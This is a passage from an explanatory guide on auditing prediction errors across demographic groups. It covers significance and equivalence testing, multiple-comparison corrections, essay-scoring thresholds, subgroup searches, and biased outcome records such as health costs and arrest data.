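Suppose 80% of the 400 protected students took a hard exam paper, compared with 20% of the 1,600 comparison students. Weighting the comparison students to match the protected group's mix of papers raises the standard error of the gap from 1.12 to 1.35. The estimate relies heavily on the 320 comparison students who took the hard paper, so the 1,600 provide only as much information as about 490 would in an unweighted average.

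Matching can also reduce the standard error if the matching variable explains much of the scatter in the errors. If errors on each paper had a standard deviation of 15 instead of 20, the matched gap's standard error would be 1.01. With matched pairs, the auditor should treat the difference within each pair as one observation and account for any comparison member who appears in several pairs.

### Why a non-significant gap does not show equality

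The gap of 1 mark between the 400 and the 1,600 students was not significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.2 to 3.2. If the true gap were 2 marks, an audit of this size would find a significant result only 43% of the time.

Gursoy and Kakadiaris nevertheless classify a system as fair whenever their main test fails to reject the null hypothesis. They say the method works well in small samples, since ten cases can be enough for a significant result at the 1% level. But with five cases in each group, a permutation test of the means can reach that level only if every error in one group is larger than every error in the other. Almost any system would be classified as fair with so few cases, and a developer who wanted that result could get it by testing very few people.

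An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof by requiring evidence that the gap is small. The auditor first chooses a margin, the largest gap that would not matter, and then tries to reject the hypothesis that the true gap is at least that large in either direction. At the 5% level, the auditor can reject it if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within the margin.

With a margin of 2 marks, the interval in the example is:

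1.0 ± 1.645 × 1.12 = −0.8 to 2.8

The upper end is above 2, so the system fails. The data rule out a gap of −2 but not one of +2. The audit has therefore shown neither a difference nor equivalence. For the system to pass with the same estimated gap, the audit would need about 3.4 times as many people in each group.

The margin has to be based on the consequences of an error, not on the statistics alone. For example, it could depend on how many marks typically separate students a college admits from those it rejects. When a result is inconclusive, Wang suggests collecting more evidence and considering whether the possible harm justifies precautions in the meantime.

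### Small groups

The smaller group limits the precision of the comparison. If only 25 protected students took the exam, their mean error would have a standard error of 20 / √25 = 4, and adding more comparison students could not bring the gap's standard error below 4.

*Machines imitating humans scoring systems and the risk of bias*, from the US education research organisation WestEd, recommends collecting extra papers from small groups. This makes the groups' mean errors more precise without distorting them, but the auditor must then reweight the data to get a correct overall figure.

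Significant results from small groups also tend to be exaggerated. *Problems with the concept of statistical significance*, a set of course notes, calls this the significance filter. With 25 protected students, only a gap of about 8 marks or more would be significant. If the true gap were 2 marks, any significant estimate would be at least about four times the true size or have the wrong sign.

### Many comparisons

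An auditor who runs 20 independent tests of a system with no gaps has a 64% chance of at least one significant result. Several standard corrections reduce this risk. Suppose tests of five groups give *p*-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.400.

| Method | How it works | Significant gaps |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Compare each *p*-value with 0.05 | 4 |
| Bonferroni | Compare each with 0.05 / 5 = 0.01 | 1 |
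| Holm | Compare the smallest with 0.05 / 5, the next with 0.05 / 4 and so on, stopping at the first failure | 2 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | Find the largest *p*-value that is no more than its rank × 0.05 / 5, and accept it and all smaller ones | 4 |

The Bonferroni and Holm corrections limit the chance of even one false alarm. Holm gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never flags fewer gaps, so Bonferroni has little advantage except simplicity. Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps it flags, which suits a broad search better than a finding that could end up in court.

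Hao and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o agreed with an expert human coder as well as a second human did, for four racial groups on each of three tasks. Two of the 12 tests had *p*-values below 0.05. On a negotiation task, GPT-4o did better than the second human on white participants' messages (*p* = 0.013) and worse on Asian participants' messages (*p* = 0.020). Neither result survives any of the corrections for multiple testing. The researchers attribute the result for Asian participants to the low statistical power of a small sample, but low power makes a significant result less likely, and the number of tests is a better reason for doubt.

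In a separate test, GPT-4o's agreement with the expert on that task was significantly lower for Black participants than for white participants. Hao and colleagues argue that this was not bias against Black participants, because GPT-4o matched the expert about as well as the second human did on Black participants' messages and unusually well on white participants' messages. That explains how the gap arose, but if the gap is real, GPT-4o still coded white participants' messages more reliably.

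### How large a gap matters

With enough data, almost any gap becomes statistically significant. If the exam audit had 100 times as many students, a 1-mark gap would have a *t* of about 9. But dividing that gap by the standard deviation of the errors gives a standardized gap of 1 / 20 = 0.05, which most people would call very small.

Johnson and McCaffrey (2023), in *Evaluating Fairness of Automated Scoring in Educational Measurement*, show why an audit needs to check both the size of a gap and its statistical significance. They built a simple engine to score three reading questions, each with more than 16,000 answers. They then compared racial groups at the same true score (the average score that human raters would give), using methods that correct for random error in individual ratings. Group differences were significant on all three questions in one test and on two in another.

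The largest difference on all three questions was between Asian and American Indian or Alaska Native students. It was 0.06 standard deviations on one question, 0.10 on another and 0.32 on the third, or almost a quarter of a point on the third question's four-point scale. The engine used pairs of letters to predict scores, and Asian students had repeated words from the question more often. Johnson and McCaffrey considered the differences of 0.06 and 0.10 quite small, but concluded that it might be best not to use automated scoring for the third question.

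### The limits used in essay scoring

The best-known thresholds for scoring engines come from Williamson and colleagues (2012), who recommended that the average machine score differ from the average human score by less than 0.15 standard deviations overall and less than 0.10 in any subgroup. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, report that the overall limit is still widely used. They explain that a companion rule, a correlation of at least 0.70 between machine and human scores, requires the engine to account for about half the variation in scores, but they give no such reasoning for 0.15.

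Johnson and McCaffrey describe the subgroup limit as the most common fairness check in their experience. Like Debelak and Ziegler's check, it tests each group's mean error, not the gap between groups. An engine that scores everyone 0.12 standard deviations too low passes the overall check but fails the subgroup check for every group, even though the gap is zero. If the mean errors are +0.09 for one group and −0.09 for another, both groups pass despite a gap of 0.18.

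The check can also penalise an engine for ordinary caution. An engine that minimises squared error pulls its predictions towards the average when it is uncertain. Under Johnson and McCaffrey's assumptions, a group's mean error is then:

(*ρ*² − 1) × (group's average true score − overall average)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between machine scores and true scores. If *ρ*² is 0.8 and a group averages half a standard deviation above the overall mean, its mean error is −0.2 × 0.5 = −0.10. That is enough to fail, even if the engine gives equally good essays the same average score in every group. Johnson and McCaffrey note that in 2012 ETS often rescaled its machine scores to have the same spread as the human scores, which can remove this effect.

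The result also depends on which standard deviation is used. According to RSMTool's *Evaluation Metrics*, ETS's software used Williamson and colleagues' formula, which combines the standard deviations of the human and machine scores, until version 7 switched to that of the human scores alone. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.8 for human scores and 0.5 for machine scores, and the averages differ by 0.11 points. The old formula gives 0.165, which is above the overall limit, and the new one gives 0.14, which is below it. Neither figure is comparable with the 0.05 in the exam example, which uses the standard deviation of the errors.

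Johnson and McCaffrey set no general threshold. Following ETS guidance, they suggest considering what is at stake in the test, whether a human also scores the answer, and how much the question counts toward the total score. This is more sensible than a universal threshold, but it gives the developer more discretion, so the developer should publish the chosen threshold before seeing the results.

### Combining size with significance

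SolasAI flags a gap only if it is both statistically significant and above a threshold. This avoids alarms over trivial gaps in large datasets and random gaps in small ones, but it leaves out information that a confidence interval contains. The table assumes a threshold of 2 marks.

| Estimated gap | 95% confidence interval | Flag? | What the interval shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 | 2.4 to 5.0 | Yes | A gap that matters |
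| 2.5 | 0.5 to 4.5 | Yes | A gap that may or may not matter |
| 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.9 | No | A gap too small to matter |
| 0.1 | −0.7 to 0.9 | No | At most a gap too small to matter |
| 2.5 | −1.5 to 6.5 | No | Almost nothing |

The result in the bottom row gets the same "no" as a gap shown to be negligible, although the true gap could be more than three times the threshold. Small protected groups will often produce results like this. Software should report such results as inconclusive.

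### Testing whole distributions

The error-parity test that Gursoy and Kakadiaris proposed in 2022 checks for any difference between the groups' errors, including a difference in scatter when the means are equal. It starts with the Anderson–Darling test, which compares the two groups' full error distributions and is sensitive to differences in their tails. If the result is significant, permutation tests compare the groups' means, variances, skewness (whether large errors lie mostly on one side) and kurtosis (how common extreme errors are).

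All five COVID-19 forecasts in the study failed the Anderson–Darling test at the 1% level. In the Johns Hopkins forecast, the mean error was 0% in the Whiter counties (standard deviation 59%) and +6% in the others (standard deviation 112%). Comparing means would have shown the 6-point gap, but not that the forecasts were much less consistent for the less White counties. The whole distribution also helped explain the gap in the main combined forecast, a considerable part of which came from forecasts of zero cases in the Whiter counties.

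These tests treated each county in each week as a separate case, giving at least 44,000 cases per forecast. A forecast that is too low for a county one week is likely to be too low the next, so the evidence is weaker than the *p*-values suggest. A significant Anderson–Darling result also doesn't establish a gap in average error, because a difference in scatter alone can make the result significant.

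### Searching for groups nobody named

Opposite errors in different parts of a group cancel out in its mean error, but testing every possible subgroup is rarely practical. Four characteristics with five categories each can define almost a million subgroups if a subgroup can combine several categories of the same characteristic.

In *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, Zhang and Neill (2017) developed a fast search for the subgroup with the strongest evidence of over- or under-prediction. To account for the number of subgroups searched, they simulated outcomes as if every prediction were correct, repeated the search on the simulated data, and checked how often it produced an equally strong result.

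Zhang and Neill applied the method to 6,172 defendants scored by COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, after converting its ten-point scores into probabilities. They found no significant bias by race. But the average predicted re-arrest risk for defendants with no prior offences was 38%, compared with an actual rate of 29%. After they corrected for prior offences, the search found 202 women with a predicted risk of 38% and an actual rate of 21%. These women were charged with misdemeanours and had COMPAS scores of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10. The lack of an obvious pattern in those scores suggests the search had partly fitted noise. When Zhang and Neill checked subgroups from several datasets against data they had held back, the errors ran in the same direction but were smaller.

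A more recent test looks for evidence that a badly predicted subgroup exists without having to define it exactly. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is this Model Reliable for Everyone?*, designed it for predicted probabilities. To look for over-prediction, an auditor would:

1. Choose a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points.
2. Use part of the data to train models that predict the system's errors from people's characteristics.
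3. Rank the remaining people from the largest predicted over-prediction to the smallest.
4. Go down the ranking and keep a running total of the actual errors minus the tolerance, giving more weight to people with larger predicted errors.
5. Compare the total's highest point with the highest points in simulated data, where each person's true risk is below the prediction by exactly the tolerance.

If the models have identified a group of cases with real over-prediction, the total rises early and then falls. The tolerance keeps the test from responding to trivial errors. Feng and colleagues consider such sensitivity a weakness of tests that require perfect accuracy.

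The test found over-prediction in a San Francisco hospital's model of unplanned readmissions. The total rose only briefly, which suggests that the problem affected a small subgroup. The test found under-prediction in a model that detects toxic comments, and the total rose steadily, so the problem was probably widespread. Apart from predicted risk, the most useful variable for locating the errors was how often a patient had contact with the hospital in the first model, and whether a comment was about Black identities in the second.

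This test can reveal offsetting errors and overlooked subgroups that a comparison of two means would miss. But it checks predictions against the truth and doesn't compare errors between groups, so an auditor who gets a positive result still has to measure that gap.

### What to decide before seeing the data

Besides the groups, the benchmark and the matching variables, an audit plan should specify:

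- **The hypothesis.** The plan should state that the test concerns the error gap, the significance level, and whether a gap in either direction counts. Joshi tested only for bias against Black people on several measures, so one 5-point difference in the other direction had a *p*-value of 1.
- **The independent unit.** This could be a person, a school or a county, and it determines how to calculate the standard error.
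- **The margin.** The plan should give the largest acceptable gap in marks, dollars or percentage points, with a reason. If it uses a standardized gap, it should name the standard deviation.
- **The sample size.** Each group needs enough people for the audit to detect a gap as large as the margin, and the plan should say what happens if a group falls short.
- **The main comparisons.** These should be few, with a named correction. Wang suggests treating everything else as exploratory and requiring further evidence before acting on it.
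- **Exclusions.** Wang recommends removing extreme values only when they are clearly data errors, because the people with the most extreme values are often those the system harms most.
- **The response.** The plan should say what the developer will do about a gap that matters, a negligible one and an inconclusive result.

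## When equal errors still harm and when the recorded outcome is biased

An auditor can follow such a plan, find no error gap, and still miss serious harm. An error that both groups share may be harmful, and the recorded outcomes may be wrong for one group in particular.

### When an insurer loses money on a group

In Zink and Rose's example, the payment formula is $2,000 a year too low for people with mental health and substance use disorders. Suppose it is also $2,000 too low for everyone else. The error gap is then zero, but the insurer still saves $2,000 for every person with one of these disorders whom it discourages from joining, regardless of its losses on other members.

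Health economists therefore look at the group's own mean error, which they call net compensation. Zink and Rose report it alongside the error gap (the mean residual difference).

The error gap still matters when a group's net compensation is zero. Suppose a formula is right on average for people with these disorders but $2,000 too high for everyone else. The insurer has no reason to drive away members with the disorders, but it earns $2,000 on each of the others, so it will design and advertise its plans to attract them instead. An insurer that loses the same amount on every member may well raise its premiums or leave the market rather than single out one group. An audit of payments therefore needs both net compensation, which measures the incentive to turn a group away, and the error gap, which measures the incentive to prefer other people.

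### What it cost to correct the underpayment

Zink and Rose tested several ways to correct such a formula on a random sample of 100,000 privately insured Americans. They used people's age, sex and diagnoses in 2015 to predict their spending in 2016. The 13.8% with a diagnosed mental health or substance use disorder spent an average of $11,520, compared with $5,880 for everyone else. The table compares how ordinary least squares and three of the alternatives performed on people left out of the fitting.

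| Method | Mean error, people with disorders | Mean error, others | Error gap | Variation in spending explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | −$1,872 | +$293 | −$2,165 | 12.9% |
| Penalty on the error gap | −$1,208 | +$188 | −$1,396 | 12.8% |
| Penalty on the group's underpayment | −$232 | +$34 | −$266 | 12.5% |
| Group's mean error fixed at zero during fitting | −$46 | +$4 | −$50 | 12.4% |

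The last method removed 98% of the underpayment, mainly by raising the amounts the formula adds for psychiatric diagnoses. The amount for schizophrenia, for example, rose by 180%. The method reduced fit by half a percentage point.

The experiment can't show which of the two measures is better, because they were almost proportional in these data. The errors averaged almost zero over the whole sample, so the gap was close to the group's mean error divided by the share of people outside the group. That calculation gives −1,872 / (1 − 0.138) = −2,172, within a few dollars of the actual gap. The penalty on underpayment did better than the penalty on the gap, but only at one of the strengths that Zink and Rose tried. Stronger underpayment penalties led to overpayment for the group, and the model with the strongest penalty explained only 9% of the variation in spending.

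The correction's small effect on overall fit may not carry over to other data either. In one of Zink and Rose's simulations, with 1,000 people and a formula of the wrong mathematical form, fixing the group's mean error at zero cut the explained variation from 56% to −33.5%. The negative figure means the predictions were worse than predicting the average for everyone. Correcting the payment for one group can also cause another to be underpaid, although in the simulations it mostly had little effect on the second group.

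### A mean error near zero in every group

Computer scientists have extended the absolute standard to many groups at once. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, call a system multiaccurate if it satisfies the following condition for every function *c* in a chosen collection:

average of *c*(*x*) × (*f*(*x*) − *y*(*x*)) ≤ *α*

Here *f*(*x*) is the prediction for a person with characteristics *x*, *y*(*x*) is the outcome and *α* is a tolerance. Suppose *c* is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else. The average is then the group's share of the population times its mean error. Adding the negative of *c* to the collection limits under-prediction in the same way, so for a group with share *p* and mean error *m* the requirement becomes:

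*p* × |*m*| ≤ *α*

The groups can overlap, and the collection can include every combination of, say, four characteristics. But the tolerance is looser for smaller groups. If *α* is 1 percentage point, the mean error can be at most 2 points for a group that is half of the population, but up to 50 points for a group that is 2% of it. Kim and colleagues suggest choosing a small *α*, or giving historically disadvantaged groups extra weight in the test data.

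One auditing method trains a simple model to predict a system's errors from people's characteristics, then checks on new cases whether the predicted errors match the real ones. (Feng and colleagues' test for badly predicted subgroups starts the same way.) If the predicted and real errors match, an algorithm corrects the system's predictions and the audit starts again. In trials on face images, simulated diagnoses and incomes, this improved accuracy for minority groups even though minority status was not an input. The method does need other inputs that correlate with group membership.

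If every group's mean error is zero, the gaps between groups are zero too. When some mean errors aren't zero, comparing them helps show which correction the system needs. Subtracting 6 points from every prediction works if the system over-predicts by 6 points for every group, but if it does so for only one group, the same subtraction creates an under-prediction for everyone else.

Debelak and Ziegler's checks for essay scoring combine the two standards. They require the scoring engine to have comparable accuracy across groups, a mean error near zero in each group, and high enough accuracy in every group. Debelak and Ziegler tried the checks on a language model that sorted student essays into high and low quality. The data contained no demographic information, so they used the eight essay topics as groups.

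On essays it had not seen, the model agreed with the human raters in 73.3% of cases on topic 2 and 73.0% on topic 8. Wrongly high ratings outnumbered wrongly low ones by 2.8 percentage points on topic 2 and by 12.2 on topic 8, where the model gave a high rating to half of the essays that humans had rated low. Comparing accuracy alone would miss this difference. Debelak and Ziegler set no numerical limits for these checks, so a developer must decide how much accuracy to require and how much imbalance between wrongly high and wrongly low ratings to accept.

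### Equal errors near a threshold

A shared error can also change far more decisions about one group than about another. Suppose a court detains every defendant whose predicted risk of re-arrest is above 50%, and the system over-predicts that risk by 10 percentage points for everybody. Each group has 100 defendants.

| True risk | Predicted risk | Protected group | Comparison group | Detained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
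| 25% | 35% | 30 | 70 | No |
| 45% | 55% | 50 | 10 | Yes, because of the error |
| 65% | 75% | 20 | 20 | Yes |

With correct predictions, the court would detain 20 people from each group. With the error, it detains 70 from the protected group and 30 from the comparison group. Everyone has the same error, so the error gap is zero no matter which characteristics the auditor matches on.

The number of people affected depends on how many have a true risk just below the threshold:

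share wrongly detained = share with a true risk between (threshold − error) and the threshold

The group with the higher average risk isn't always harmed more. If the court detained everyone whose predicted risk was above 30%, the same error would lead it to wrongly detain 70 people from the comparison group and 30 from the protected group.

Subtracting 10 points from every prediction or raising the threshold to 60% would easily fix the harm, but someone has to know about the error first, and an auditor who published only the gap would have hidden it. The error also does no harm when decisions depend only on rank. A college that admits the 200 applicants with the highest predicted marks will admit the same 200 if every prediction is 10 marks too high.

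### Errors measured against a flawed record

All these comparisons treat the recorded outcome as correct. If it isn't, a little algebra shows what happens to the gap. For each group, let *d* be the average amount by which the recorded outcome exceeds the true one. It is negative if the records run low. Measured against the truth, a group's mean error is its mean error against the records plus *d*. Subtracting one group from the other gives:

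true error gap = measured error gap + (*d*₁ − *d*₀)

If the records are wrong by the same amount in both groups, the last term is zero and the measured gap is correct, even though both mean errors are wrong. This is an advantage of comparing the groups' mean errors with each other over holding each to an absolute standard.

Žliobaitė warns that a system can pass by reproducing discrimination and fail by treating everyone alike. Both are extreme cases of the formula. Suppose the average essay is worth 60 marks in both groups, but teachers take 10 marks off the work of protected students.

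| System | Average prediction, protected group | Average prediction, comparison group | Measured gap | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts every recorded mark perfectly | 50 | 60 | 0 | −10 |
| Predicts 60 for everyone | 60 | 60 | +10 | 0 |

An auditor who doesn't know how biased the records are can use the formula to calculate how much bias would explain the whole measured gap. For a gap of +3 marks, teachers would have to have under-marked protected students by 3 marks relative to the others. The auditor can then judge whether that is plausible, for instance by having a sample of essays marked again without names.

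### Health costs in place of health needs

The best-known example of a flawed outcome comes from Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They studied commercial software that US health systems use to find patients for care-management programmes, which offer extra attention from nurses and doctors. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million Americans a year. The software they studied did not use race as an input. It was meant to identify people with complex health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict what each patient would cost.

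Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. An audit of errors in predicted cost would have found little wrong. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. Relative to white patients, the software therefore under-predicted Black patients' costs by about $1,500, or 4%.

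The result was very different when the scores were compared with patients' health. At the score that triggered automatic referral to the programme, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Counts of diagnoses can be biased, since people who rarely see a doctor have fewer chances to be diagnosed, but laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, anaemia and kidney failure than white patients with the same score.

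Both results can be true because hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues list possible reasons, including poverty, distance from care, distrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the reasons, a model that predicts cost accurately has to understate Black patients' illness relative to white patients'.

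They then trained three new models on the same data to predict different outcomes. The table describes the patients in the top 3% of each model's scores.

| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

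Changing the predicted outcome nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, to 26.7%. The study's more famous finding is that correcting the bias would have raised the Black share of automatically referred patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. That increase comes from a simulation that swapped healthier white patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, mistakenly present it as the effect of replacing cost with a closer measure of need. Because the simulation used illnesses that no model could have known in advance, the 26.7% is a better guide to what predicting a different outcome would achieve.

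Doctors could overrule the software, but they corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients had been chosen at random from people with similar scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer then worked with Obermeyer and colleagues and tried predicting a combination of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to build similar improvements into a later version.

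Researchers still draw on the study. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) developed a measure of bias in health datasets because, they said, most earlier work had tried to repair the models. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* (2026) cites the case as evidence that training data can be a source of bias.

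Ragnedda and Ruiu want every important audit to ask who chose the outcome, which alternatives they considered and why the measure represents the real goal. They anticipate the objection that auditors shouldn't make policy, and answer that the choice of outcome is already a policy. An auditor can respect both points by calculating the error gap for every plausible outcome in the data and publishing all the results. Doing this with the hospital's data would have revealed the problem without requiring the auditor to decide what the programme was for.

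### Arrests as a measure of offending

Risk tools in criminal justice have a similar problem, because courts want to know who will commit a crime, but the data record only arrests. If police make an arrest for one in five offences by members of one group and one in ten by members of another, a person with two arrests has typically committed 10 offences if they belong to the first group and 20 if they belong to the second.

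Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, estimated how much offences that did not lead to arrest affect comparisons of Black and white people's scores on four risk tools. They calculated scores for 10,000 people with criminal records in Harris County, Texas, and matched Black and white people on age, sex and arrests. Black people's scores were higher by 0.5 to 2.8% of each tool's range. The researchers then used national surveys of drug users and crime victims to estimate the number of offences without an arrest, and assigned simulated offences to the people in the sample. When they matched on this fuller record, the difference grew to between 4.5 and 11.0%.

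Matching on arrests hid most of the estimated difference, so this is probably a case of included-variable bias. However, the larger figures depend on the simulation. Nobody knows which people committed the missing offences, and the surveys were national while the arrests came from one county. The result for Black and white people held up under other assumptions, but the result for Hispanic people did not, partly because the victim survey had too few Hispanic offenders to estimate their arrest rates.

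For some violent crimes, arrest records seem to understate rather than exaggerate Black people's offending relative to white people's. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states had recorded between 2007 and 2016. Police arrested white and Black offenders at similar rates for murder and rape, but generally arrested white offenders at higher rates for assault and robbery. Most of that difference arose because arrests were rarer in places where more of the offenders were Black. The researchers suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that Black communities with a history of over-policing may cooperate less with police.

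Correcting for differences in how readily police arrest each group can therefore widen or narrow an error gap, depending on the offence. Where police arrest Black offenders more readily, as many studies have found for drug offences, a tool that over-predicts Black people's re-arrest over-predicts their re-offending by even more. This could apply to PATTERN's general tool. For robbery, the over-prediction of re-arrest would overstate the over-prediction of re-offending. Fogliato and colleagues could study only crimes that police knew about, so there is no reliable estimate of the size of either correction.

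In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) use the flaws in arrest data to challenge the common claim that fairness makes predictions less accurate. Critics measure the loss of accuracy against re-arrests. If re-arrests are biased, a change that makes a tool worse at predicting them may leave it just as good at predicting crime, or even better. This reasoning is sound, and it applies equally to the half-point of fit that Zink and Rose gave up, since they measured fit against recorded spending.

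Their evidence on offending is weaker. They write that they know of nothing to support the presumption that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate, and that reliable data exist only on arrests. If only arrest data are reliable, nobody can show how large the bias in arrests is either. Some independent evidence exists for violent crime. Fogliato and colleagues note that the racial make-up of offenders in victims' reports roughly matches that of people arrested.

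### Outcomes recorded only for some people

Zilka and colleagues also mention the criticism that researchers can evaluate risk tools only on people who were released. A detained defendant has little chance of being re-arrested, just as a rejected applicant has no chance to repay a loan.

Missing outcomes can make mean errors appear to differ between groups when they are actually equal. Suppose a tool predicts a 30% risk for every defendant. In both groups, half have a stable home and a true risk of 20%, and half don't and have a true risk of 40%, so the tool's mean error is zero for each group. The data don't include who has a stable home, but judges can see it. The judges release everyone in the comparison group, but only those with a stable home in the protected group.

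| | Protected group | Comparison group | Error gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error, released defendants | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| Mean error, all defendants | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An auditor with data on released defendants would find that the tool over-predicts for the protected group by 10 points. The judges' stricter standard causes this over-prediction, and matching can't remove it because the data don't record people's homes. If the judges had been stricter with the comparison group instead, their standard would have hidden a real over-prediction of 10 points for the protected group.

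The auditor can at least calculate how wrong the result might be. Half of the protected group was detained. The group's overall re-arrest rate would be 10% if police would have re-arrested none of these people, and 60% if police would have re-arrested all of them. The true gap could be anywhere from −30 to +20 points. That range is too wide to show whether the tool is biased, but the data can't support a narrower one. A lender can narrow such a range by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, but a court can't easily do the same with defendants it considers dangerous.

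Decisions can also change the outcomes of the people selected. If a care programme keeps high-scoring patients healthy, their scores will look too high in hindsight. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks to rule out a large effect of this kind before comparing scores with health.

### From a matched gap to a claim of discrimination

If the recorded outcomes are sound, an error gap between matched groups makes it less likely that the system is making the same error for everyone, or that the matched characteristics explain the difference. Someone who alleges discrimination still needs to show what caused the gap, whom it harmed, and that no good reason justifies it.

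Finding the cause usually takes more than the audit data. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, describe visa records that list each applicant's country, religion, work and result. Officials who hold an applicant's religion against them and officials who ignore it could produce identical records, because religion and country are correlated. Kusner and Loftus recommend experiments, such as showing doctors two patient profiles that are identical except for names associated with different ethnic groups.

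Experiments of this kind are easier to run on software than on people, since an auditor can change the name on 10,000 essays and score them all again. But ethnicity is associated with more than a name, and Kusner and Loftus warn that such experiments can underestimate discrimination. A scoring engine might give an essay the same score whatever name is on it, but still give lower scores to essays written in a dialect. This makes it hard to interpret the extra fifth of a point that GPT-4o took off Asian American students' essays in Johnson and Zhang's study.

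A gap in prediction errors between groups causes harm only if some results are better for people than others. Žliobaitė makes this a condition of discrimination and gives the example of a loan at 3% interest instead of 5%. The gap also has to affect a decision. If a tool overstates the risk of defendants whom the court would release anyway, nobody is worse off unless someone later uses the scores for another purpose.

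The last element, justification, often depends on whether the decision-maker had an alternative. In one of Žliobaitė's examples, a club admits only people who show a driving licence, which excludes people who can't see well enough to drive. The club may have a good reason to check identity, but a passport would work just as well. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite research showing that developers can almost always build several equally accurate models for the same task. A developer who chose the one with the largest gap between groups can't use accuracy to justify that choice.

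The health software shows that such a case can be strong even when the error gap in the predicted outcome is close to zero. Obermeyer and colleagues traced the cause to the use of cost as the outcome, and the harm was that sicker Black patients missed out on extra care. Justification is the only element in real doubt. The patients ranked highest by the cost model accounted for 16.5% of spending, compared with 12.1% for those ranked highest by the model of chronic conditions. A health system could cite that difference to justify the cost model if it wanted only to find its most expensive patients, but not if it said it was looking for the sickest.
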